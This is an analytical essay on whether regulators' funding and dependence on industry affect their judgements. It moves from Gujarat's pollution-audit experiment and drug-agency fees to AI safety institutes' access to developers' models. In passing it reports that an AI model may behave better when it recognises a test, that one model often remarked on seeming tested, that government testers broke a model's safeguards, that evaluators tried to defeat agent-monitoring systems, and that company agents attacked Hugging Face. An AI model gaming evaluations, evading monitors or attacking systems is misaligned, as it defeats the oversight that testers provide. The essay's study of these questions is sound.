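No country has randomly assigned drug applications to fee-funded and tax-funded agencies, which would be the best way to learn whether fees change a regulator's decisions. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in India that changed who paid pollution auditors, and from comparisons of medicines regulators that depend on fees to different degrees. The experiment had a large effect, but it changed several other things along with the payment.

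### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories with high pollution potential must have an outside firm audit them every year. The state's High Court introduced the rule in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

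Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as companies hire their financial auditors and some AI developers hire firms to test their models. Among other safeguards, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

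Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. By lot, they moved 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

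- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study, and nothing from the plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

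Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of ordinary plants. The auditors there did not know this might happen, so the comparison shows how they behaved when they expected no checks.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but the colleges found 59% of plants above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, with 73% between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in this range, because it passes and doesn't stand out.

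The next table covers all the pollutants. Its figures for reformed audits are calculated from the study's estimates. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.

| Auditors' readings compared with the colleges' | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings within the limit | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Extra readings just under the limit | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |
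| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors may not have caused all of the gap at ordinary plants, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. That would not explain why so many readings were just under the limit. About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, but correcting for this barely changed the main results.

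Several audit firms, 15 of them in the second year, worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the reformed system. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones.

The evidence on actual pollution is weaker. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that emissions at reformed plants were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the fall was in water pollution. A few ordinary plants with extremely high readings accounted for part of the estimate. Capping such readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers gave reasons to think the readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage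 points, which could easily be chance.

These results make sense if the dirtiest plants cleaned up only part of the way. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where readings were up to one and a half times the limit. More accurate reports probably reduced pollution only because the regulator was willing to act on them.

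### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't isolate the effect of who pays the auditor. The reform also changed how much auditors earned, how plants got their auditors, the chance that someone would catch a false reading and, later, the reward for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have stayed valuable whoever paid. Auditors could also have taken the extra money and reported as before if nobody had checked their readings.

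The timing of the changes suggests that tying auditors' pay to accuracy mattered. At the start of the first year, auditors at reformed plants reported pollution about 0.22 standard deviations higher than auditors at ordinary plants. On the study's fitted trend, this gap had closed by the end of the year. The gap then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations as the second year began, when accuracy started to affect pay.

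Duflo and colleagues attribute the narrowing to plants cutting their pollution, and the jump to the new pay rule. If they are right about the jump, auditors must still have been under-reporting a good deal at the end of the first year, even though plants no longer chose or paid them. Independent funding would then not have been enough without a penalty for inaccuracy. However, this part of the evidence is not experimental. The researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of the second year, and the number of audit firms working at reformed plants rose from 18 to 27.

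### How far the result applies to drug review

In the ordinary system, auditors knew that a plant unhappy with an audit could hire someone else. A drug sponsor can't choose a different agency for US approval, and its fee goes to the FDA rather than the reviewer and doesn't depend on the decision. The FDA already resembles the reformed system in these respects, so the 80% fall in false reports doesn't show how much drug reviews would improve if taxes paid for them.

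| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit | FDA review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The plant | Researchers, by lot | The FDA |
| What the examiner earns | A price agreed with the plant | A flat sum, later adjusted for accuracy | A government salary |
| Whether those examined can negotiate the terms | Yes, each plant separately | No | Yes, as an industry, every five years |
| Whether outsiders repeat a random sample of the work | No | Yes | No |

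The industry's influence over the FDA comes through fee renewals, and nothing in the experiment resembled that. The experiment would have been a closer parallel if an association of factory owners had negotiated how many days an auditor could spend on each plant.

The result applies more directly to some other parts of medical regulation. In Europe, makers of many medical devices choose and pay the private "notified bodies" that certify their products. A company that wants to sell a drug in several European Union countries without using the central procedure can choose which national agency leads the assessment. In both cases, an examiner could attract business by being easy to deal with.

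The two cases also involve different kinds of error. Some of the Gujarat auditors were apparently making up pollution readings, which someone else could check with a new measurement ten days later. Critics worry that FDA reviewers may give a doubtful drug the benefit of the doubt, and it may take years to learn whether they were wrong. Incentives that stop people from inventing data won't necessarily correct a sincere but overly hopeful judgement.

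### How other countries fund their regulators

Most large medicines regulators now depend on fees. For the BMJ article *From FDA to MHRA*, Demasi (2022) asked six of them about their funding, openness and decisions. Its figures are mostly for 2020 or 2021.

| Regulator | Budget from industry | Decisions that were approvals | New drugs approved by expedited routes | Routinely receives individual patients' data |
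|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 50.5% | 83% | 16% | No |
| United States | 65% | 69% (drug centre) | 68% | Yes |
| Japan | 85% | Not disclosed | 26% | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 86% | 98.5% | 36% | No |
| European Union | 89% | 88% | 50% | No |
| Australia | 96% | 94% | 20% | No |

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates the assessment of most new drugs for the European Union, has become steadily more dependent on fees. They supplied 20% of its funding in 1995 and 75% in 2010. For 2026, they make up about 91.5% of its €615.5 million budget, according to EMA's *Funding* page. EMA's *Budget 2026* (2025) lists expected fees of €563 million, 38% more than in 2024. About €240 million of the budget goes to national regulators, whose staff do much of the assessment.

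Australia has moved the other way. Its Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) expects fees and charges to provide about 74% of its funding for 2026–27, according to its *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement 2026-2027* (2026). Much of the fall from 96% probably reflects new public money for work that the government thought companies should not pay for, such as handling medicine shortages and registering orphan drugs. Companies still pay for the review of ordinary prescription drugs, so the TGA's reviewers may be no less dependent on companies than before.

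Australia also consults companies about what they pay. In late 2025 the TGA held separate meetings with 13 industry groups about the next year's charges. A public consultation followed, and at least 20 of its 21 submissions came from companies or their associations. The government then chose the more expensive of two options, raising fees by 4.8% and annual charges by a little over 6%. Because Australian law sets the time limits for reviews, these talks are mainly about money, whereas the American ones also cover deadlines.

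The British and Canadian shares in the table are about five years old. In 2005 a House of Commons committee worried that fee income could lead the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) to "lose sight of the need to protect and promote public health". According to a UK government record of the meeting, the MHRA's chief executive has since told a minister that he wanted to expand the agency's fee-earning work and work more cooperatively with industry. In 2026 *Q1 MHRA Letter from Julian Beach* announced a consultation on reforming the agency's fees.

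### Why comparing countries cannot settle the cause

Among the five regulators in the BMJ's table that disclosed an approval rate, those with larger fee shares tended to approve more of the applications they received. The correlation is about 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. Critics could cite this pattern, but with only five regulators, chance would produce a link that strong more than one time in five. The use of expedited routes has almost no correlation with fee share (−0.04).

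Even a stronger correlation would be hard to interpret. Companies usually apply first in the United States, so regulators elsewhere often see a drug after the FDA has judged it, and companies may never send them the weakest candidates. That alone should make those regulators' approval rates higher. Refusals are also hard to compare, because companies can often reapply after the FDA refuses a drug, while in Europe a company that expects a refusal may withdraw its application before the agency decides. Review times have a similar problem, because some regulators don't count the time a company takes to answer their questions.

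The fee shares are not comparable either, because Demasi calculated them from the budget for human drugs in the United States and Canada, but from the whole agency's budget elsewhere. In Australia, the share fell by 22 percentage points after the government took over the cost of some other work.

Governments that charge high fees may also want quick decisions for other reasons. In July 2026 the UK government's *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) economic growth goals* (2026) set targets intended to make the regulator support economic growth. If the MHRA becomes more lenient, it could be responding to ministers, to companies or to both. Causation may also run the other way, since a regulator that attracts more applications collects more fees.

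Fee dependence is not a reliable sign of shallow review. Of the six regulators, only the FDA and Japan's regulator routinely obtained individual patients' data, and Japan's fee share was 85%. Canada, which had the lowest fee share, normally relied on the company's summaries.

Demasi found many problems with regulators' transparency. For example, half of Australia's advisory committee on covid-19 vaccines had declared financial interests, but the TGA would not say which members. Her article is less reliable on safety. She cites three studies to attribute later withdrawals and warnings to accelerated approval, but one of them, Carpenter's 2008 study, is about deadlines. The TGA denied that its funding was a conflict of interest and pointed out that its fees are set in law.

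A change within one country would give better evidence, especially if reviewers' funding changed while their deadlines and powers stayed the same. Canada's move to industry fees in 1994 came fairly close to this. Lexchin found that the rate of drug withdrawals stayed flat, a result he could interpret in two ways.

### Proposed remedies

Courtney Davis, a sociologist at King's College London whom Demasi interviewed, would prefer regulators to be funded from general taxation or a levy on drug companies. She called PDUFA "the worst kind of arrangement" because it lets the industry help choose the goals by which it judges the FDA. Donald Light, a sociologist at Rowan University in New Jersey, proposed a separate safety board to investigate harm to patients, like the boards that investigate air accidents.

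Full public funding would end the fee negotiations. The Gujarat experiment gives some support for such funding, since the auditors' money came from outside the industry. But the experiment also nearly doubled their pay, to a level that covered the cost of the work. A tax-funded FDA with too few reviewers would share one fault of the ordinary audits, too little money for the work, and the agency was in roughly that position before 1992. PDUFA fees brought in $884 million in 2016, so Congress would have to replace at least that much every year, including years when it wanted to cut spending.

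Under a levy, companies would still pay, but they would not negotiate what the FDA does in return. Australia's annual charges for monitoring drugs already on sale are a levy of this kind. PDUFA's annual programme fees work in much the same way, so the main change would be to the commitment letter. Congress or the FDA would set the review goals, and companies would comment on them alongside patients and doctors.

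A levy resembles the central pool in Gujarat, which paid auditors a sum that no plant could alter. But neither group of plants had negotiated performance targets, so the experiment didn't test the effect of ending such negotiations. Companies could also lobby Congress for the same targets, and any harm from rushed reviews would then continue.

The experiment most strongly supports independent review of past decisions. Repeat measurements were tested together with other changes, but Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs that they had an effect of their own. An audit firm's reports on its ordinary plants became more accurate when a college had recently checked one of them.

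A version for drugs could give an outside team a random sample of FDA decisions each year, with the data the original reviewers had. The team would not know what had happened to the drugs since, so hindsight would not affect its judgement. Light's safety board would be less useful for this purpose, because it would start from drugs that had already harmed people.

Tying reviewers' pay to the results, as in Gujarat, would be unwise, because disagreement between two teams would not prove that the FDA had made a mistake, and reviewers could learn to guess what the checkers would say. Publishing the results might be enough for an agency that cares about its reputation. The sample would have to include refusals as well as approvals. Otherwise reviewers could protect themselves by turning down more drugs, and nobody would check whether patients had lost a good one.

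## What AI safety institutes need from developers

Drug companies need approval before selling a new medicine, but no law in Britain or the United States requires AI developers to get approval before releasing a model. Each country has a government body that tests advanced models, often before their public release. Taxpayers fund both bodies, so they don't depend on industry fees as the FDA does, but developers decide whether to give them access to a model.

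### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, after a summit at Bletchley Park, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, but not bias or freedom of speech.

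AISI's stated mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page. AISI can't order a developer to hand over a model, change it or delay it. Other public bodies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, can use what it finds.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not give the period the money covers. Taxpayers fund AISI's work, with one small exception. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the partners in the Alignment Project, AISI's £27 million grant scheme for outside researchers. The partners' contributions support the grants, not the institute's own testing.

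In July 2026 the UK government broke up AISI's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. The government's *Machinery of Government changes* shows that the Cabinet Office also took charge of AI strategy and of spreading AI use across the public sector. AISI therefore answers to a department that has its own reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

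The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new priorities were American competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Its tasks include reaching voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks to national security.

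In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though "CAISI" is still the more familiar name.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is slightly more than the FDA charges to review two new drugs. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total at about $15 million, because the center also has a government loan. AISI has almost six times that much money and more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

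CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader, and has had no permanent director since July 2026. The head of NIST is running it in the meantime. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared this would politicise the center's findings. Others thought it might bring the center more influence and money.

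| | UK AISI | CAISI | FDA drug review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Taxes | Taxes | Industry fees, about 65% |
| Can demand evidence from companies | No | No | Yes |
| Can keep a product off the market | No | No | Yes |
| If the examiners need more time | The developer may release anyway | The developer may release anyway | The drug stays off the market |

A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million. The bill would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to abolish, but according to Transformer it would mostly let the center continue its current work.

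### Getting the right model

Testing before release lets a developer fix a fault while few outsiders can exploit it. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers may keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so testers also need to know how much their copy differs from the one customers will get.

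Institutes may need a version of the model that customers never see. Commercial models usually refuse to help with weapons or hacking, and separate filters may block dangerous answers. If the model refuses a request, the tester learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could do for someone who got round them. Testers therefore want one version with the safeguards on, to see how easily they break, and another with them off, to measure what the model can do. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, which suggests that they don't always do so.

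Information about training helps testers interpret the results. If the training data included the test questions, the model's score will exaggerate its ability. If the developer trained the model on examples of safety tests, it may behave better in a test than in use. Testers can look for signs of both, but the developer has the training records. The FDA has a similar problem with harms that a sponsor's trials did not measure. It can refuse approval until the sponsor supplies more evidence, whereas AISI and CAISI can only ask developers for more information.

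### Time and computing power

A dangerous behaviour that a model shows only occasionally is easy to miss in a short test. Suppose that it appears in 1 of every 200 attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − 0.995ⁿ.

Suppose also that each attempt takes two hours.

| Time allowed | Attempts the developer lets testers run at once | Total attempts | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
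|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 120 | 45% |
| 2 days | 10 | 240 | 70% |
| 5 days | 10 | 600 | 95% |
| 2 days | 50 | 1,200 | 99.8% |

In the first row, testers are more likely than not to miss the behaviour. The last row shows that more computing power can make up for a short deadline, but only partly, because people still have to design the tests and read the records of what the model did. A model can also behave badly in situations that nobody thought to test, however many attempts the testers make.

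AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it can use for its own research and for testing models that anyone can download. But the leading commercial models normally run on computers that the developer controls, so testers also need the developer to provide enough computing capacity, either free or at a price they can afford.

Using developers' models can be expensive. The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body from AISI, will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it can use to run their models without paying. If the companies supply the full amount, their contribution will be worth twice the government's at the prices they set. A lab that relied on such credits would have a financial reason to avoid offending the companies, even though it received no cash from them.

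### Permission to publish

Developers have good reasons to want some control over what testers publish. A report could reveal trade secrets or explain how to defeat a safeguard before the developer has fixed it. But if developers can also block reports because they are embarrassing, the public will see mostly favourable results.

The government can restrict publication too. In June 2026, the Trump administration blocked CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. A shortage of public reports is therefore weak evidence that developers are stopping testers from publishing.

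### Why one company has so much influence

A single AI developer has more influence over its testers than a single drug company has over the FDA. CAISI has announced agreements with only five developers, and any of them could withdraw. If the developer of the most capable model withdrew, the center would lose its agreed access to the model that might matter most.

Losing access wouldn't automatically reduce either institute's budget, but it could weaken the case for funding it. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham was urging other countries to give AISI a leading role in AI safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An institute that could no longer test the latest models would be a poor candidate for that role. Its leaders therefore have some reason to keep developers content, but they also have a reason to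 find serious faults, since a tester that never found any would soon look unnecessary.

### What is public about the agreements

The US institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint safety research. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

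On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before and after release, research and information sharing, and they allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other parts of government may take part. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the agreements and did not explain why.

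In Britain, AISI gets its access through voluntary agreements with the major developers. The government has also made wider deals with the same companies. In February 2025, on the day it renamed the institute, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The Sovereign AI unit, a separate team from AISI, negotiated the partnership, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. Ministers planned similar agreements with other companies. A government that is asking a developer for investment may be reluctant to quarrel with it over a test, even if the two teams have no contact.

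The announcements leave out most of the terms that would show how independent the testing is:

- how many days testers get before release;
- whether they must receive a version without safeguards, or may only request one;
- what the developer must disclose about training;
- whether it can edit or block a published report;
- what happens if it withdraws or ignores a serious finding.

The FDA's agreement with drug companies is much easier to examine than the institutes' agreements with AI developers, because the FDA publishes the commitment letter and minutes of the negotiations. Some secrecy makes more sense for AI testing, which can involve classified information about weapons, but the institutes could still disclose the minimum testing time or the rules on publication.

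### What a developer risks by refusing

A developer could turn down both institutes without breaking British or American law. But it would lose free advice from specialists, some of whom know more about weapons or intelligence threats than its own staff. It might also appear to be hiding something, and legislators could use the refusal as an argument for compulsory testing.

The US government has other ways to hurt a developer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* says CAISI's director took part in talks to restore access to the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. But CAISI seems to have tested a model only days before the company had to take it offline, and Transformer found that the center had little influence over the decision. Cooperation had not protected Anthropic, and a penalty encourages companies to accept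 testing only if refusing makes the penalty more likely.

Cooperating with AISI could even get a developer into trouble with the American government, which American companies have more reason to fear than the British one. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. *ΗΠΑ*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes the companies as having to choose between withholding the models from AISI and displeasing the White House.

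British ministers recognise that their position is weak. After AISI resumed testing the latest models in October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Developers have often supported government testing. By August, OpenAI had asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and backing. It may have wanted a competent tester, as drug companies want an FDA with enough reviewers. It may also have preferred a voluntary body to a stricter one, which would have led to the same request.

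### People who have worked on both sides

Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those who do learned by working for the companies that build the models. Both institutes have hired people with that background for senior posts.

| Person | Post at the institute | Relevant earlier or later work |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, AISI | Earlier led OpenAI's governance team |
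| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, AISI | Earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, CAISI | Earlier led work on model alignment at OpenAI |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US institute, to February 2025 | Later joined Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | Director of CAISI for four days, April 2026 | Earlier a researcher at Anthropic |
| Chris Fall | Director of CAISI, April to July 2026 | Earlier at the Energy Department and the non-profit MITRE |

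Leung is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Not every leader has come from a developer. Adam Beaumont, who became AISI's interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete, who was director by September 2026, had advised a prime minister on AI.

Kelly's case most resembles the moves researchers have studied at the FDA. The US institute signed its 2024 agreement with Anthropic while she was director, and she joined the company the following year. Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job affected the agreement. The institutes are too small and new for a study like Yang's.

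Most of the other moves in the table went from a developer to the institute. Someone who arrives from a company may share its assumptions about which risks are serious, or may have left because of doubts about its safety. They are also better placed to notice what the company has left out. The research on SEC officials who came from industry suggests that old loyalties fade with time in government, but many AI specialists may not stay long. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should attract talented people for "tours of duty". He was responding to a real difficulty, since such people could earn far more in the private sector. But people on a short tour know they will soon need another job, and developers are the obvious employers.

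Staff at AI safety institutes are subject to the usual rules for government employees. In the United States, CAISI's staff face the same limits as FDA reviewers on job negotiations and on what they may do for a new employer. New staff should generally avoid specific matters involving a recent employer for a year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, although their agency can make an exception. In Britain, civil servants may need permission for up to two years after leaving to take an outside job, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying.

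These rules don't explain why Burns lost his post. The White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of the company. His past employment could have been a legitimate concern, but officials could have addressed it by keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic. Christiano's earlier job at OpenAI has not barred him from CAISI.

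### Laws that can compel access

The European Union has powers that both institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

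This changes the consequences of refusing, but the Commission still isn't a gatekeeper like the FDA, because the Act doesn't require developers to get its approval before releasing a general-purpose model. An evaluation may therefore come after millions of people have started using the model. The Commission's legal power to see a model is also of limited use without the money to examine it properly and staff who can tell whether the information they receive is complete.

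Some American states have turned to private auditors. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The requirement will make it harder for a developer to avoid outside scrutiny altogether, but compulsory audits can still be lenient, as those in Gujarat were.

California enacted two laws on AI auditing and oversight in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. As drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify developers' models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. The enacted laws may differ from these drafts. Approving auditors in advance could keep out incompetent or dishonest ones, but it would help less if developers could still choose among the approved auditors and pay them directly.

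A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would take a similar approach nationally. CAISI would license and oversee private auditors, and leading developers would have to use one. According to Transformer, the draft would not force a company to carry out its auditor's recommendations. CAISI would move out of NIST and could receive $100 million. In July the draft was unlikely to pass in the current Congress, mainly because of a dispute over how far it should override state laws.

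Britain has not yet decided to require anything of this kind from developers. In October Narayan announced plans to amend a cybersecurity bill so that serious AI incidents and near misses could be identified and reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Under these plans, developers would still give AISI access voluntarily.

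### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding".

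Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access to computer systems. It should also commission independent outside assessments and set up an independent board committee to receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company deals with any problems they find.

A board committee could make bad news harder for managers to ignore. But the company still commissions the assessment, as the factories did under Gujarat's ordinary system. It could hire a strict auditor to find its own faults, or a lenient one mainly to get a favourable report, and outsiders might not be able to tell which it had hired.

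The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators and help fund them. AISI and CAISI also test models, so the paper's summary overstates the problem when it says that safety claims "rely entirely" on tests by developers or by assessors they select. But the proposal does address the weakness in the accord, because money from a common pool would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, as it did for the auditors in the Gujarat experiment. Evaluators would still need a developer's permission to test its model.

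By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises. It had set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to examine the risks of advanced AI and recommend what the government should do. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the group has 120 days, so its recommendations are due in early 2027 unless Trump extends its work.

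## Whether dependence on developers has changed the testing of AI models

AI safety institutes have existed only since late 2023, and nobody has yet studied their judgements statistically, as Carpenter did the FDA's. Developers have clearly limited which models outsiders could test, when, and for how long. There is much less evidence that testers soften their findings to keep that access. The best example is a private evaluator that described its own concessions. AISI, however, has published several findings that developers can't have wanted.

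### Models that came late or not at all

In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that governments and leading AI companies would test new models together before release. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Politico reported the following spring that Google DeepMind had shared models with the UK institute in advance, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) also reports that three of the four main developers failed to give the access requested, though it probably relied on the same reporting. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs then asked the next government to name the companies that had refused.

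The companies had some excuses. Nobody had published the exact terms of the 2023 agreement, so the companies may have promised less than Sunak implied. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then at Meta, said companies could not satisfy a separate body in every country. The AI Security Institute was also very new. By May 2024 it had hired just over 30 technical researchers, and a developer could reasonably have doubted that they would finish in time.

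In February 2024, China Daily relayed a Financial Times report that people close to the companies had already urged the institute to work faster and had pointed out that its tests did not legally oblige the companies to change or delay a release. Drug companies had to pay fees to get faster reviews from the FDA, but AI developers could ask for faster testing without offering anything in return.

Private evaluators had similar trouble getting access to models. In the first half of 2023, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. But it seemed to have had no special access since then, according to the 2024 blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*.

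The main complaint of 2025 was about Google DeepMind, which Politico had credited with cooperating. In March the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later. On 28 April it added a 17-page document that mentioned outside testers but did not name them, according to TIME. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of breaking commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

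Google DeepMind replied that AISI and other outside testers had examined the model. But AISI got the model only after its public release, too late to affect the decision to launch. The Seoul commitments, as Nolan describes them, mainly concerned disclosure, so the late test may not have broken them. The company's initial failure to say who had tested the model is harder to defend.

Outright refusals seem to have become rarer. In September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with the British and American institutes. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw this sharing as part of an effort to avoid strict rules. If that is right, the institutes' access depends partly on the threat of legislation, and could shrink if legislators lost interest. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute still described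 AISI as technically excellent but reliant on companies' cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

### How long testers get

Testers who get a model before release may have little time with it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for safety tests. One person who tested GPT-4 before its 2023 launch recalled having six months.

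More recently, Apollo Research, a private evaluator, received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release in February 2026, according to the model's system card. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often on seeming to be in a test that Apollo declined to draw firm conclusions without many more experiments.

AISI also ran out of time with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its specialists found a general way around the model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own outside testers had confirmed the repair. But AISI could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI released the model anyway. By contrast, a drug company that repairs a faulty factory has to wait until the FDA accepts the repair. OpenAI's release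 timetable cut AISI's work short, but the case does not show that AISI softened its conclusions as a result.

Work not tied to a release can last longer. The periods in the next table come from MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), METR's *Updates*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarises an OpenAI post.

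| Work | Period |
|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, 2026 | Six days at OpenAI |
| METR tries to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, 2026 | Three weeks |
| METR and Redwood Research do the same at OpenAI, 2026 | Three weeks |
| Transluce, another evaluator, checks OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks |
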